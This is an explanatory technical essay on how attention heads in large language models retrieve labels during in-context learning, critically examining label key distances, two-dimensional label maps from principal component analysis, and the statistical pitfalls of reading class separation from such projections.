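Wang and colleagues don't specify which layers or heads of GPT2-XL they used for the distances. A head's vectors have 64 entries, so they can't vary in more than 64 independent directions, but Wang and colleagues report results for M = 100 and M = 200. They probably joined the vectors of several heads, perhaps all 25 in a layer, which would give 1,600 entries. The code supplied with the paper should settle this.

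Joining the heads' vectors changes what the distance measures. The dot product of two joined vectors is the sum of the heads' separate dot products, so the distance reflects how much the summed logit difference varies. Two heads that respond to the query in opposite ways would cancel out, and a head that attends almost entirely to the attention sink would count as much as one that contributes a lot to the answer.

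Some pooling across heads seems sensible, because key distances from a single head would be a noisy guide to what the whole model does. Yu and Ananiadou suggest that the heads that read labels work like voters, and Gao and Gao's results fit that description. In Qwen3-4B, about ninety heads do the final lookup, and disabling any one of them lowers the margin by at most 0.09 nats. Within one such head, the query's class shifts the attention logits by only 0.2 to 0.4, compared with a spread of about 0.5 between individual labels.

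### Do similar keys cause the confusion?

A model might confuse Entity and Description because it represents their questions similarly, rather than because of a fault in its attention to the labels. Questions of both kinds can start with "What is", for example. Label tokens collect information from the sentence before them, so the two label keys would also be similar. The queries would be similar too, and the model would struggle to separate the classes by any mechanism. Close keys would still be a useful warning sign, but moving them apart might not fix the errors.

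An experiment could change only the keys. Gao and Gao came close to this in tasks with two classes, when they replaced one demonstration's sentence. They attribute most of the fall in the margin to the keys at the label tokens, but their table of effects lists that figure under keys and values together. A smaller comparison patched the two separately in the eight lookup heads with the sharpest attention. Patching only the keys lowered the margin by 0.55 nats, while patching only the values raised it by 0.10. This supports the premise that the keys help to determine which label the model gives. It doesn't show that labels with closer keys are easier to confuse. Testing that would take a task with several classes and a gradual change in the distance between two keys.

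### A later test without demonstrations

Nobody seems to have repeated the TREC experiment on another model. Li and colleagues came closest, using four two-class datasets. On each dataset, they tried about 31 pairs of label words, such as "support" and "undermine" or "validate" and "refute", and measured the cosine similarity between the two words' keys in Llama 3 8B and Flan-T5-xl. If similar keys cause confusion, label pairs with more similar keys should give worse results.

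None of the eight combinations of model and dataset showed a significant correlation. The coefficients ranged from −0.28 to 0.02, and seven were negative, as the hypothesis predicts. With 31 label pairs, a correlation has to reach about 0.36 in size to be significant at the 5% level, so the test could detect somewhat larger effects but could easily have missed a modest one. On the same four datasets, a measure of how unevenly the neurons in Llama 3's last layer were activated correlated with performance at −0.38 to −0.49.

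This is weak evidence against the method, because the test differs from the original in important ways. It used no demonstrations, so the keys held no information about example sentences, only about the label words and their place in the list of options. Cosine similarity also ignores how the queries vary. In the made-up example, "Location" and "Number" are equally far from "Person" by plain distance, and only the weighting shows that one pair is much harder to separate. The outcome measure also differed. Li and colleagues used the F1 score, which is based on the labels the model gives, so a constant preference for one label would lower it however far apart the keys were.

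## Mapping label representations inside one attention head

Cho and colleagues drew a map of which queries would favour which label, for one prompt and one attention head. They plotted the mapped label representations on two axes and coloured each point of the background by the label that a query there would favour. The map adds to what the distance between two keys shows, which is only how easily a head can tell two labels apart. It illustrates the last step of their three-step account of in-context learning.

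### Encode, merge, retrieve

On this account, the model first encodes each sentence, in both the demonstrations and the query, at the forerunner token that follows it. It then merges each demonstration's encoded sentence into its label token. Induction heads at the last colon then retrieve the label tokens whose sentences resemble the query and copy their contents, which the model uses to produce its answer.

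To test the encoding step, Cho and colleagues compared the hidden states with sentence vectors from BGE M3, a separate model built to represent whole texts. For each of 512 texts, they listed the 64 nearest neighbours under each model and measured the overlap between the two lists. Unrelated vectors would share 12.5% of their neighbours. In Llama 3 70B, the overlap was highest at the forerunner token, where it rose over roughly the first 28 layers. A simple classifier could also recover the sentence's class from the hidden states at that token. It averaged the hidden states for each class over 256 labelled examples, then assigned a new text to the class with the nearest average. At layer 34 it was right 84.27% of the time, compared with 66.19% for the full model's own answers.

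However, these hidden states encode much more than the class. In the conference poster for *Revisiting In-Context Learning Inference Circuit in Large Language Models*, the hidden states for the same sentence placed after zero and after twelve demonstrations had a cosine similarity of only 0.35, while those for two different sentences, both placed after twelve, had a similarity of 0.83. A head that compared the raw vectors would therefore match sentences largely by position, so it needs a query-key matrix that picks out the class and ignores most of the rest.

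To study the merging step, Cho and colleagues used letters as labels, because ordinary label words cluster by class before the model has processed anything. The hidden states at the label tokens gradually came to resemble those at the forerunner tokens, with a jump once the forerunners had finished encoding their sentences. Replacing correct labels with wrong ones barely changed the number of heads that copied content from forerunner to label. The model does this copying throughout the prompt, from each token into the next. Cho and colleagues think the label's correctness matters only afterwards, when the copied sentence content is added to the label's own content and either strengthens it or, if the two disagree, partly cancels it. This could help explain why a few wrong labels in a prompt often do little harm.

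### How labels get their information

Wang and colleagues think the label tokens themselves collect information from the demonstrations. Cho and colleagues think the forerunner token collects it and the label token then copies it from there. Wang and colleagues' isolation experiment and compression test can't show which view is right. The isolation experiment cut each label token off from everything before it, including the colon, and the compression test supplied stored hidden states for the formatting words as well as the labels.

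Cho and colleagues offer two arguments for their view. The first is that label tokens do poorly on the nearest-neighbour measure, apart from a high starting value that comes from the label words. This is weak evidence, because a label token could hold the whole sentence while the label word still determined its nearest neighbours. The second is that accuracy falls sharply when they cut the connections from the demonstrations' sentences to the forerunner tokens, which shouldn't matter much if the label tokens took their information directly from the sentences. But cutting the connections from the forerunners to the labels, which their own account relies on, does far less damage. A forerunner token cut off from its sentence might also supply misleading information rather than none, so the drop in accuracy doesn't show how much the labels normally take from it. Labels probably get their information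 by both routes. The map doesn't depend on which route they use, because it only requires the label tokens to hold the information by the time the induction heads read them.

### Correct induction heads

Cho and colleagues count a head as an induction head if its attention from the last colon to all the label tokens totals more than 5k/n, where k is the number of demonstrations and n the number of tokens. This threshold is five times what the labels would get if the head spread its attention evenly over the prompt. To count as a correct induction head, it must give the tokens of the correct label more than 5k/(cn), where c is the number of possible labels. For a prompt of 60 tokens with four demonstrations and two labels, the thresholds are 0.33 and 0.17.

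More than half of the induction heads were not correct ones. But a head can pass the second threshold without favouring the correct label. If it splits 0.34 of its attention evenly across two "positive" and two "negative" labels, the correct label gets 0.17, which is just enough to pass. A head can also fail because the prompt doesn't contain the correct label. With four demonstrations drawn at random, this happens about 6% of the time when there are two equally common labels, and 48% of the time when there are six. Cho and colleagues' main ablations included such prompts, and their head counts probably did too.

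Their other measure, correct label assignment, is more informative:

correct label assignment = attention to correct label tokens / attention to all label tokens

For the made-up head in the film-review prompt, this is 0.37/0.50, or about 73% with unrounded weights, the same as its share of the kernel vote. Both calculations leave out the attention sink. Cho and colleagues found low values when they averaged over all heads and when they compared the raw hidden states without a query-key matrix, but much higher values for the best heads. They conclude that most heads copy from the labels almost at random, which would favour whichever label is more common in the prompt, and that only a minority compare sentences in a way that suits the task.

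The useful heads differ somewhat from task to task. Cho and colleagues measured the overlap between two datasets by counting how often each head qualified as correct on each one, where a score of 1 means identical counts. According to the poster, SST-2 and MR, both sets of film reviews with two labels, score 0.83. SST-5, which grades film reviews on a five-point scale, scores only 0.59 with SST-2 but 0.75 with TREC, which has six question types. The overlap may therefore depend on the number of labels at least as much as on the subject.

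### Drawing the map

Cho and colleagues built the map from a single SST-2 prompt in Llama 3 70B. They took the label tokens' hidden states from layer 30, which are the input to layer 31, the layer with the most correct induction heads. They multiplied these states by the query-key matrix of head 32, the best in that layer, and separately by that of head 9, the worst. The poster lists "correct rates" of 0.95 for head 32 and 0.00 for head 9 without defining the term. It is probably how often each head passed the threshold, since a head that merely mixed up the labels would have a correct label assignment near 0.5 rather than 0.

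They then ran a principal component analysis on the mapped label representations and plotted them on the first two components, with circles for "positive", crosses for "negative" and a triangle for the zero vector. Each head has four panels, for 1, 2, 15 and 16 demonstrations.

The background colour shows the attention assignment. If m_i is the mapped representation of label i, the value at a point p is

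A(p) = Σ_positive p · m_i − Σ_negative p · m_i

Blue means that a query at p would favour the "positive" labels, and red the "negative" ones. Cho and colleagues describe this value as an estimate of the model's prediction and cite Wang and colleagues for the idea.

As written, the formula doesn't quite work. The point p has two coordinates, but each m_i has 8,192 entries, so their dot product is undefined. The point must first be lifted back into the full space:

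p̃ = b + p₁v₁ + p₂v₂

Here v₁ and v₂ are the two principal components, and b is a starting point, either the zero vector or the mean of the mapped labels (the paper doesn't specify which). Changing b adds the same amount to A(p) everywhere, which can shift the boundary between blue and red but can't rotate it. A third option is to skip the lifting and multiply p by each label's coordinates on the plot. This gives the same colours as b = 0 when the two classes have equally many labels, which is impossible with 1 or 15 demonstrations because those numbers are odd. Readers can check the code released with the paper to see which version produced the colours.

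The formula also leaves out the constant √d, the rescaling of the hidden states and the rotation by position. The map has no marker for the real query, so readers can't determine the model's answer for that prompt from the map alone.

### A straight boundary

Because A(p) is a sum of dot products, the label vectors can be added up first:

A(p) = p̃ · g, where g = Σ_positive m_i − Σ_negative m_i

However many demonstrations there are, the colours depend on the labels only through the single vector g. A(p) changes at a constant rate across the plane, so the boundary where it equals zero is a straight line. A real attention head applies a softmax, so the total attention on the two classes is equal where

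Σ_positive exp(p̃ · m_i / √d) = Σ_negative exp(p̃ · m_i / √d)

This boundary is also straight when each class has one label, but it can curve when classes have more. For example, if both "positive" labels are at (0, 0) and the "negative" ones are at (1, 0) and (0, 1), the softmax boundary is e^x + e^y = 2 (leaving out √d), while the linear boundary is x + y = 0.

The two methods can also disagree about the answer. Suppose that the "positive" labels are at (2, 0) and (−1, 0), both "negative" labels are at (0.6, 0), and the query is at (2, 0). Again leaving out √d, the logits are:

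| Label | Position | Logit | Exponential |
|---|---|---|---|
| positive | (2, 0) | 4.0 | 54.60 |
| positive | (−1, 0) | −2.0 | 0.14 |
| negative | (0.6, 0) | 1.2 | 3.32 |
| negative | (0.6, 0) | 1.2 | 3.32 |

The linear sum is 4 − 2 − 1.2 − 1.2 = −0.4, so the map is red at this point. But the softmax gives the "positive" labels 54.73 out of 61.37, or 89% of the attention on labels. They differ because the poor match at (−1, 0) cancels half of the excellent match at (2, 0) in the linear sum but gets very little weight in the softmax. They also disagree over much of the plane, since the linear map is red everywhere to the right of the vertical axis, whereas the softmax favours "negative" only in a strip about 0.09 wide.

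How much this matters depends on the size of the logits. When z is small, exp(z) is close to 1 + z, so with equally many labels in each class the linear sum usually has the right sign. Dividing all four logits in the table by 25 is enough to make the softmax slightly favour "negative" too. In the lookup heads that Gao and Gao studied in Qwen3-4B, the logits of individual labels vary by only about 0.5, so a linear map of those heads might be a reasonable guide. It would be less reliable for a sharper head. When the classes are equally common, a head that puts 90% of its label attention on the correct class needs logits about 2.2 higher for that class, and exp(2.2) is about 9, while the linear approximation gives 3.2. Head 32 could well be this sharp, since it was chosen as the best in its layer.

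Cho and colleagues did use real attention weights in a separate test on SST-5. They converted each head's attention on the five labels into a predicted probability for each label, and compared these predictions with the model's own probabilities. In each layer, they kept the five heads whose predictions came closest. These heads did better than a random baseline, but that is weak evidence because they were selected for how closely they matched the model.

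### Separated and mixed labels

Cho and colleagues conclude from the map that a good head tends to separate the two classes of label, while a bad one is more likely to mix them so that no straight line can divide them. They found similar patterns in four more randomly chosen SST-2 prompts, though the comparison still uses heads picked for being the best and the worst.

A head can choose the right label even when the classes aren't linearly separable, though separation plausibly helps. Suppose the "positive" labels are at (1, 1) and (−1, −1) and the "negative" ones are at (1, −1) and (−1, 1). No straight line separates the classes. Each class adds up to zero, so g is zero and the linear map is blank. Yet the softmax gives more weight to "positive" wherever the query's coordinates have the same sign and to "negative" wherever they differ. This arrangement could arise if one axis represented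 a film's genre and reviews expressed approval differently in each genre. A head with this arrangement could choose the right label for every query and still look useless on the map.

### Why accuracy levels off

The map changes a great deal when the number of demonstrations rises from one to two, but hardly at all when it rises from 15 to 16. Cho and colleagues think this explains why accuracy stops improving once a prompt has enough demonstrations. New demonstrations come from the same distribution as the old ones, so a new label will probably land within the region the others already cover and add little to the pattern of attention.

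Much of this would happen whatever the model did. Each demonstration adds one vector to g or subtracts one. If a head separated the classes so well that every demonstration moved g by one unit in the same direction, the second demonstration would double g's length, and the sixteenth would add less than 7%. With only one demonstration, one of the two classes is also missing, so the formula has nothing to subtract. If Cho and colleagues fitted new principal components for each panel, the plots would change for that reason too, especially when there are very few points.

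A head that mixes the classes should settle more slowly, because its contributions to g point in different directions and partly cancel. If 15 contributions had equal lengths and random directions, their sum would typically be about 3.9 times as long as one contribution, and a sixteenth could turn it by up to 15 degrees. The map's stability is therefore some evidence of how consistently a head arranges the labels. It is much weaker evidence of accuracy, since a map can settle on a poor boundary as easily as on a good one.

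Whether a new label falls inside the covered region also depends on how many dimensions are considered. On a two-dimensional plot, a sixteenth point may well fall among the first 15. But 15 points span at most 14 dimensions, and this head can use up to 128, so in the full space a new point would almost always fall outside the region. Even a label inside the region still adds its own vector to g.

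Cho and colleagues found that demonstrations also help the early layers encode later sentences. This benefit might level off too, which is another possible reason for the plateau. Tracking both the map and the encoding as the number of demonstrations grows, across several tasks, could distinguish the two explanations. If the map explains the plateau, accuracy should level off sooner on tasks where the map settles sooner.

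### A similar picture in a model of molecules

*In-Context Learning for Few-Shot Molecular Property Prediction* (Fifty, Leskovec and Thrun, 2023) similarly uses projections and attention patterns to study CAMP, a much smaller transformer with about 100 million parameters. CAMP predicts a property of a molecule, such as whether it inhibits a certain protein, from a few molecules for which the answer is known. Each demonstration is a single vector that joins representations of a molecule and its label. The query has a special "unknown" label instead. Unlike in a language model, every vector can attend to every other, so the demonstrations' representations can depend on the query.

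Fifty and colleagues plotted a query and seven demonstrations on two principal components, before and after they passed through the transformer. Afterwards, a straight line could separate the positive demonstrations from the negative ones. This surprised them because CAMP discards the demonstrations' final vectors, and nothing in its training rewards separating them. They also found vertical stripes in the attention matrices of many heads in the earlier layers. Each row shows where one molecule attends, and the stripes appear because molecules with the same label attend to the same columns. In one head, all the positive demonstrations attended strongly to the query and two negative demonstrations, while all the negative ones attended strongly to a single positive one.

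Fifty and colleagues then changed one demonstration's label from negative to positive and kept the molecule the same. The demonstration's vector barely moved in the plot of vectors before the transformer, but it switched to the positive side in the plot of vectors after it. The query's attention to this demonstration also changed, to about the same level as its attention to the other positive demonstrations. So CAMP seems to sort demonstrations by the label they are given, whatever the molecule. The researchers hypothesize that CAMP similarly moves the query towards one group or the other and bases its answer on where the query ends up. The label change supports the idea that CAMP sorts demonstrations by label, but it doesn't show that the query's position on the plot determines the answer.

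## What a two-dimensional projection leaves out

The map in *Revisiting In-Context Learning Inference Circuit in Large Language Models* uses principal component analysis to reduce each mapped label representation to two coordinates. This method finds the plane that keeps the most variance among the labels, without considering the queries. Because the head's logits depend on both labels and queries, the plane may leave out whatever makes the head prefer one label to another, and a prediction read from the map may be wrong.

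### Three parts of a logit

Write h for the query's hidden state, m_i for the mapped representation of label i, and m̄ for the mean of all the m_i. Relative to this mean, label i has coordinates x_i and y_i along the first two principal components, v₁ and v₂. The remainder, r_i, is at right angles to the plane:

m_i = m̄ + x_i v₁ + y_i v₂ + r_i

Taking the dot product with h and dividing by √d splits the attention logit into three terms:

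z_i = h · m̄ / √d + (x_i h · v₁ + y_i h · v₂) / √d + h · r_i / √d

The mean term is the same for every label. Only the in-plane term depends on the labels' positions on the plot, and the plot omits the off-plane term.

The share of variance that the two components explain shows how short the r_i are overall. But the off-plane term also depends on how far the query extends outside the plane, so even a short r_i can matter a lot. The term is guaranteed to be zero only if every r_i is zero, which is always true with three or fewer labels because any three points lie in a plane.

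### When the mean term cancels

Centring does not change the softmax among labels. The mean term multiplies every label's exponential by the same factor, exp(h · m̄ / √d), which cancels when each exponential is divided by their sum.

In the linear sum that colours the map, the mean term cancels only if the two classes have the same number of labels. Otherwise, the sum includes the mean term multiplied by the difference in label counts. Suppose there are eight "positive" and seven "negative" demonstrations, with a mean term of 5. Each "positive" label has a logit of 4.79 and each "negative" label 5.24, so every "negative" label matches the query better. The linear sum is 8 × 4.79 − 7 × 5.24 = 1.64, which favours "positive" only because there is one more "positive" label. The softmax gives the "negative" labels 58% of the attention on labels. With a mean term of zero and the same differences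 between labels, the linear sum would be −3.36 and would favour "negative", as the softmax does.

The mean term also affects how the head divides its attention between the labels and the attention sink. A larger mean term raises every label's logit equally, so the head copies more from the labels, although their arrangement on the plot doesn't change.

Gao and Gao found a shift of this kind in Qwen3-4B. One direction in the hidden state at the end of the prompt indicates whether any label has appeared more than once. They added this signal, at its natural strength, to prompts with four different labels. In three of the lookup heads, the sink's logit fell by 1.75, 3.25 and 3.65 nats relative to the matching label's, while the gap between matching and non-matching labels widened by only 0.34 to 0.48 nats. Without the signal, one of these heads put 91% of its attention on the sink. A map of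 the labels can't show this change, because it omits the sink and centring removes whatever the labels have in common.

### A split in the third dimension

The off-plane term can decide the answer even when it accounts for very little of the variance. In the example below, each of the four labels has a mapped representation with three entries, and the query is at (0, 0, 4). The logits again leave out √d.

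| Label | Full vector | Position on the plot | Logit | Exponential |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| positive | (3, 1, 0.5) | (3, 1) | 2 | 7.39 |
| positive | (−3, −1, 0.5) | (−3, −1) | 2 | 7.39 |
| negative | (3, −1, −0.5) | (3, −1) | −2 | 0.14 |
| negative | (−3, 1, −0.5) | (−3, 1) | −2 | 0.14 |

The mean is zero and the principal components are the three axes. The squared entries add up to 36 on the first axis, 4 on the second and 1 on the third, so the first two components explain 40/41, or 97.6%, of the variance. On the plot, each class occupies two diagonally opposite corners of a rectangle, so no straight line can separate the classes. By the standard that Cho and colleagues apply to their maps, this is a bad head. Yet the "positive" labels get 14.78 out of 15.05, or 98%, of the attention on labels.

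The plot places this query at (0, 0), where every in-plane term is zero and the two classes seem to tie. A query of the same length along the first axis, at (4, 0, 0), would actually produce a tie, because one label of each class gets a logit of 12 and the other gets −12. So the direction with 88% of the variance can't separate the classes by itself, but the direction with 2.4% separates them completely.

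How much the discarded direction matters depends on where the queries are. For a query at (0, 0, 0.4), the "positive" labels would get only 60% of the attention, but the labels, the plot and the explained variance would not change. The components are based on the variance among labels, so finding out which of those differences the head uses requires real queries.

Conversely, the plot could show a clean split between two classes that hardly affects the attention. This would happen if the classes were far apart along the first component but every real query had a coordinate near zero there.

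### Easy and hard features

Models sometimes give a feature much less variance than its importance would suggest. Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024), in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, trained a small network on strings of 32 ones and zeros. The network had to report one entry of the string, which is easy, and whether the sum of four other entries was odd, which is hard. It learned to perform both tasks perfectly, even on new strings.

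In the last layer before the output, the first two principal components showed two tight clusters that matched the easy feature, with no visible trace of the hard one. With only those two components, the network still got the easy feature right every time but did no better than chance on the hard one. Accuracy on the hard feature rose above chance only with four or more components. Dropping the top components instead preserved the hard feature better than the easy one.

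The hard feature appeared in their plots once they looked at the third component. It became visible slightly before the network's answers recovered, perhaps because the output layer depended on more than one of the discarded directions, or because the plots and the accuracy test used different training runs. As they trained networks on more easy features, the hard one moved to later components, so adding a third axis isn't a general solution. The nonlinear plotting method t-SNE did somewhat better with one easy feature but had the same problem with several.

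*The Blessing and Curse of Dimensionality in Safety Alignment* (Teo, Nguyen and Abdullaev, 2025) reports that two kinds of prompt looked mixed on the first two components of Gemma-1.1-7B-IT's last layer, but a plane could separate them once the third component was included.

Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2025) later reported in *Representation biases* that the easy feature accounted for over 50% of the variance and the hard feature for around 5%, although the output layer used both in the same way. This is partly because networks usually learn easy features first, and partly because a complex feature can be represented in more ways, which spreads its variance over more directions. In the earlier experiments, rare features also accounted for less variance than common ones of equal difficulty.

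If the same biases apply to labels, film reviews are a favourable case for a two-dimensional map, because sentiment is common in ordinary text and probably easy for a large model to represent. Cho and colleagues drew their map only for SST-2, and a map might work less well for a task with an unusual rule, even if the model performs that task correctly.

Variance is still worth considering. Lampinen and colleagues point out that their network has only two outputs, so only two dimensions of its last hidden layer can affect its behaviour. Searching the low-variance components would therefore turn up mostly noise. They also stress that the features which stand out in such plots do affect the network's answers. Other features may affect those answers too, even if they don't stand out in the plots.

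### Variance in language models

GPT-2 is the clearest example of this mismatch in a language model. Quemy (2026), in *Function Lives Where Variance Doesn't*, found that two directions hold 90% of the variance in the final layer of the smallest GPT-2. Keeping only the first 32 components, which hold about 99% of the variance, still raised the model's perplexity from 29.3 to 269. *Variance Is Not Importance* (2026) reports a similar result for the middle of the network, where keeping eight dimensions with about 95% of the variance gave a perplexity of 3,441. It defines a direction's importance as its variance multiplied by the output's sensitivity to it. In an attention logit, the query's coordinate along a direction serves as that sensitivity.

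In the final layers of the Pythia and Qwen models that Quemy tested, however, the directions with the most variance roughly coincided with those that matter most to the output. With 32 dimensions, Qwen2.5 had a perplexity of 183 when they were chosen by variance and 189 when they were chosen by their effect on the logits. Both are far worse than the intact model's 13.2, so 32 dimensions were too few with either method.

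Predicting the next word in ordinary text, as in these experiments, takes hundreds of dimensions, but choosing between two labels may take only one. Quemy found that about six coordinates were enough to estimate the uncertainty of GPT-2's next-word predictions, although the full predictions needed hundreds. Gao and Gao found that, in each two-class task, the attention heads that write a sentence's class into its label token do so along a single direction. A two-dimensional map can show that direction only if it is among the two along which the label tokens' representations vary most. With many demonstrations on varied subjects, these representations may vary more with topic, length or position than with class.

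Explained variance also depends on where in the model it is measured. In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), a single component explains 91% to 93% of the variance in layers 3 to 7 of Pythia-160M. At the model's output, it explains 64% before the final normalisation and 6% after it. Attention heads read normalised hidden states, so a projection of the raw states may show a direction explaining much more variance than it does in the heads' input.

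### Familiar and new data

A plane can reproduce a head's behaviour on the data used to choose the plane but fail to do so on other data. Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues tested this in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models* (2024) by replacing parts of a model with simplified versions and comparing its predictions with the original model's.

Their first task used sequences of balanced brackets, with 20 types of bracket nested up to ten deep. They trained transformers with two layers and one attention head per layer, and scored them on closing brackets at least ten positions after the matching opening one. The second head has to find the most recent unmatched bracket, a lookup that resembles finding the right label. The researchers simplified this head in three ways:

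- They projected its key and query vectors onto a few leading directions, using singular value decomposition (SVD), a close relative of principal component analysis.
- They grouped the vectors into clusters and replaced each one with the centre of its cluster.
- They left the vectors alone but gave all the attention to the position with the highest logit.

The first two methods used vectors from 1,000 training sequences. On new sequences with familiar patterns of opening and closing brackets, the simplified model needed only four dimensions to make almost exactly the same predictions as the original. On unfamiliar patterns, the original was still almost always right, but the simplified model often disagreed with it. With deeper nesting, the original was right about 75% of the time. An eight-dimensional version failed in some cases that the original handled, such as brackets nested 11 or 12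 deep, so studying only the projection would lead someone to underestimate the original model.

The third method, which gave all the attention to one position, erred in the other direction. It matched the original well on familiar and unfamiliar patterns but was slightly more accurate on deeper nesting. There, the original sometimes gave the right bracket the most attention and still answered wrongly because other positions got too much. This also matters for label maps, because we can know which label matches best without knowing how much attention the others get.

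Friedman and colleagues suggest that the leading directions capture coarse features, such as whether a bracket's depth is odd or even, and miss finer distinctions that the model needs in harder cases. The odd-even pattern was in the third component, and they plotted the first and third components instead of the first two.

The second task used larger, four-layer models trained to predict the next character in Java functions with brackets nested up to three deep. Projecting one head at a time produced simplified models that matched the originals less well on JavaScript, PHP and Go than on Java. The match was not clearly worse on Java functions with deeper nesting, perhaps because real code offers other clues to the right bracket.

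The largest gap came from a head that seems to be an induction head. When the next character belonged to a name that had appeared earlier, reducing this head from 64 dimensions to 16 lowered agreement with the original model to 75% on Java and as little as 61% on other languages, counting only cases the original model got right. The models were small and the task was not few-shot labelling, but label maps describe this kind of head, and it lost accuracy even with 16 dimensions, eight times as many as a map has.

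The label map uses even less data, because its plane is computed from the labels in a single prompt. A direction's meaning can also change within one text. *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (2026) found that a direction that marks a statement as factual at the start of a conversation may mark it as non-factual by the end, although the representation of general information mostly stayed the same. A map that works with four demonstrations may therefore need to be recomputed for forty.

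### Checking a projection

None of this makes projections useless. A researcher who has the model's weights can check how much a particular map leaves out.

Reporting the explained variance is the simplest check. The number of labels should be reported with it, because a high figure is easier to reach with fewer labels. Two components always explain all the variance for three labels, but they could explain as little as 2/15, or 13%, for sixteen. A low figure is a clear warning, but a high one is reassuring only if the queries don't extend far outside the plane, as the example with 97.6% showed.

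Placing real queries on the map shows whether they fall where the labels' differences matter. In Qwen3-4B, Gao and Gao identified two heads that supply 40% of the effect of the query's class. The direction in which these heads write has a cosine similarity of only 0.07 with the direction that marks the class in the label tokens, so a query and its matching labels could look unrelated on a plot of raw hidden states even though the lookup heads match them. The map should therefore show the labels after multiplication by the query-key matrix, as Cho and colleagues draw it, which solves this problem.

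The map also needs a note of each query's distance from the plane. If the map's starting point b is set to a real query's off-plane part, the linear sum is exact for that query. In the example, the map is blank when b is zero and solid blue when b is (0, 0, 4). The same colours can apply to many queries only if their off-plane parts have similar effects.

The most direct check compares the projected logits with the full ones. For several hundred test queries, a researcher can calculate each class's share of the label attention from the full logits, then again from the in-plane term alone, and count how often the favoured class changes. In the example, the share for "positive" falls from 98% to 50%. If the shares hardly change, the plane has kept what the head uses to choose among the labels. The test should include queries from other datasets and prompts of other lengths, following Friedman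 and colleagues.

If a map fails this check, a better choice of plane may help. The same problem arises in compressing the keys that a model stores for earlier tokens. Abdali, Ko and Cameron (2026) note in *AttSVD* that an SVD of the raw keys can waste dimensions on directions that no query uses, so they first weight the keys by the queries' second moments, QᵀQ, where the rows of Q are the query vectors. Unlike Wang and colleagues' distance between label keys, their method doesn't subtract the mean query first, so it can keep a constant preference for one label.

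In the four-label example, if the queries have a mean of zero and standard deviations of 0.2 on the first two axes and 4 on the third, the weighted sums of squares are 1.44, 0.16 and 16. The third axis now accounts for 91% of the total and becomes the first component, with both "positive" labels at 2 and both "negative" labels at −2. The method isn't given the class of each label, so it can't produce this split by optimizing for it.

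Lesens, Rakhshan and Rabusseau (2025) proved in *KQ-SVD* that the best approximation of the logits with a given number of dimensions comes from an SVD of the products of keys and queries. Using the keys alone is generally worse, and so is finding shared directions for the stacked keys and queries, as Friedman and colleagues did. Doubling every query and halving every key would leave all the logits unchanged but could change which directions the stacked method keeps. A better choice of directions might therefore narrow some of the gaps that Friedman and colleagues found.

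Even the best two dimensions may be too few. The compressed models in *AttSVD* matched the originals on long-document tasks with up to about half the usual memory, and one setting keeps 64 of a head's 128 dimensions. A label map could need far fewer dimensions, because it only has to compare a few labels, while those models have to preserve attention to every word of a long text. Comparing the projected and full logits of head 32, which Cho and colleagues chose for their clearest map, would show whether two dimensions are enough for that head.

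## Other reasons why label clusters may separate

A map that passes these checks may show the "positive" labels on one side and the "negative" labels on the other even if the head has not learned to sort the demonstrations by class. The separation could come from chance, from using the correct answers to choose the head, or from the label words themselves, which differ regardless of the sentences they follow.

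### Splits by chance

A straight line may still separate positive from negative points when the labels have nothing to do with the points' positions. How often this happens depends on how many of the 2ⁿ ways to label n points "positive" or "negative" a line can reproduce. *Classification and Generalization Capabilities of Linear Threshold Units* (Cover, 1964) calculates this number for a simple classifier that adds up weighted inputs and answers according to the sign of the sum. *Cover's Function Counting Theorem (1965)* (Orhan, 2014) gives a short derivation by adding one point at a time.

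In the plane, let L(n) be the number of labellings of n points that some line separates. When a new point arrives, each of these labellings extends to the new point in at least one way. It extends in two ways if a separating line can pass through the new point, because a tiny shift of the line then puts the point on either side. A line that turns full circle around the new point passes each old point twice, so lines through the new point produce 2n labellings of the old ones. Therefore

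L(n + 1) = L(n) + 2n

Since L(1) = 2, this gives L(n) = n² − n + 2.

| Points | Possible labellings | Separable by a line | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 16 | 14 | 87.5% |
| 6 | 64 | 32 | 50% |
| 8 | 256 | 58 | 22.7% |
| 16 | 65,536 | 242 | 0.37% |

The formula assumes that the points are in general position, which in the plane means that no three lie on one line. If they are not, fewer labellings are separable (*Function-Counting Theory for Low-Dimensional Data Structures*, 2026), so the figures in the table are upper limits.

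The table also includes unbalanced labellings, such as all "positive", which any line with all the points on one side separates. Four points have six labellings with two labels of each class. A line can separate four of the six if the points form the corners of a convex quadrilateral, and all six if one point lies inside the triangle formed by the others. For eight points in a ring, with four labels of each class, a line can separate 8 of the 70 labellings, or 11%. For sixteen points in a ring, with eight labels of each class, it can separate 16 of 12,870, or 0.12%.

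So a clean split of four labels is almost worthless as evidence, and *Revisiting In-Context Learning Inference Circuit in Large Language Models* usually uses four demonstrations. A line can always separate two distinct points, so a clean split can distinguish a good head from a bad one only in the map's panels for 15 and 16 demonstrations.

Chance is a poor explanation for a split among sixteen labels in a head that the researcher picked in advance, but a better one if the researcher searched through many heads or planes to find the split. If the labels were random, about 19 of the 5,120 heads in Llama 3 70B would still separate all sixteen. A researcher who can plot any two of the first ten principal components can choose from 45 planes in each head, and about ten of those would separate eight random labels.

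*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) shows that such a search can find correlations by chance, even in an untrained model. The title refers to a 2009 study that put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people, and found "significant" brain activity because the analysis didn't correct for the number of tests. The 2025 paper ran 300 film-review sentences through a version of BERT with random weights and tested principal components in each layer for a correlation with sentiment. Some passed the usual 5% threshold, as about one in twenty should by chance. According to the paper, the correction was left out on purpose, and these weak correlations would probably not survive it.

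Cho and colleagues chose head 32 for its attention to the correct labels, not by searching through plots for a clean split, so luck alone probably doesn't explain the split in its map. A permutation test could check this by shuffling the colours of the sixteen points many times and measuring how often the gap between the classes is as wide as the real one. If the researcher had searched several heads or planes, the test would have to repeat the whole search for every shuffle.

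### More dimensions than points

The counting argument implies that labels separate by chance much more easily in a head's full space than on a plot. Cover showed that a random labelling has a 50% chance of being separable when there are twice as many points as adjustable weights. A line in the plane has three weights, two for its direction and one for its position, so the share in the table is 50% at six points. A flat boundary in 128 dimensions has 129 weights, so the chance is 50% at 258 points. With up to 129 points in general position, every labelling is separable.

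Each head in Llama 3 70B has 128 dimensions, so flat boundaries would separate the sixteen labels in the full space of head 32. The same is almost certainly true of head 9, which Cho and colleagues chose as the worst head in the layer. The difference they describe between the two heads appears only in the plot.

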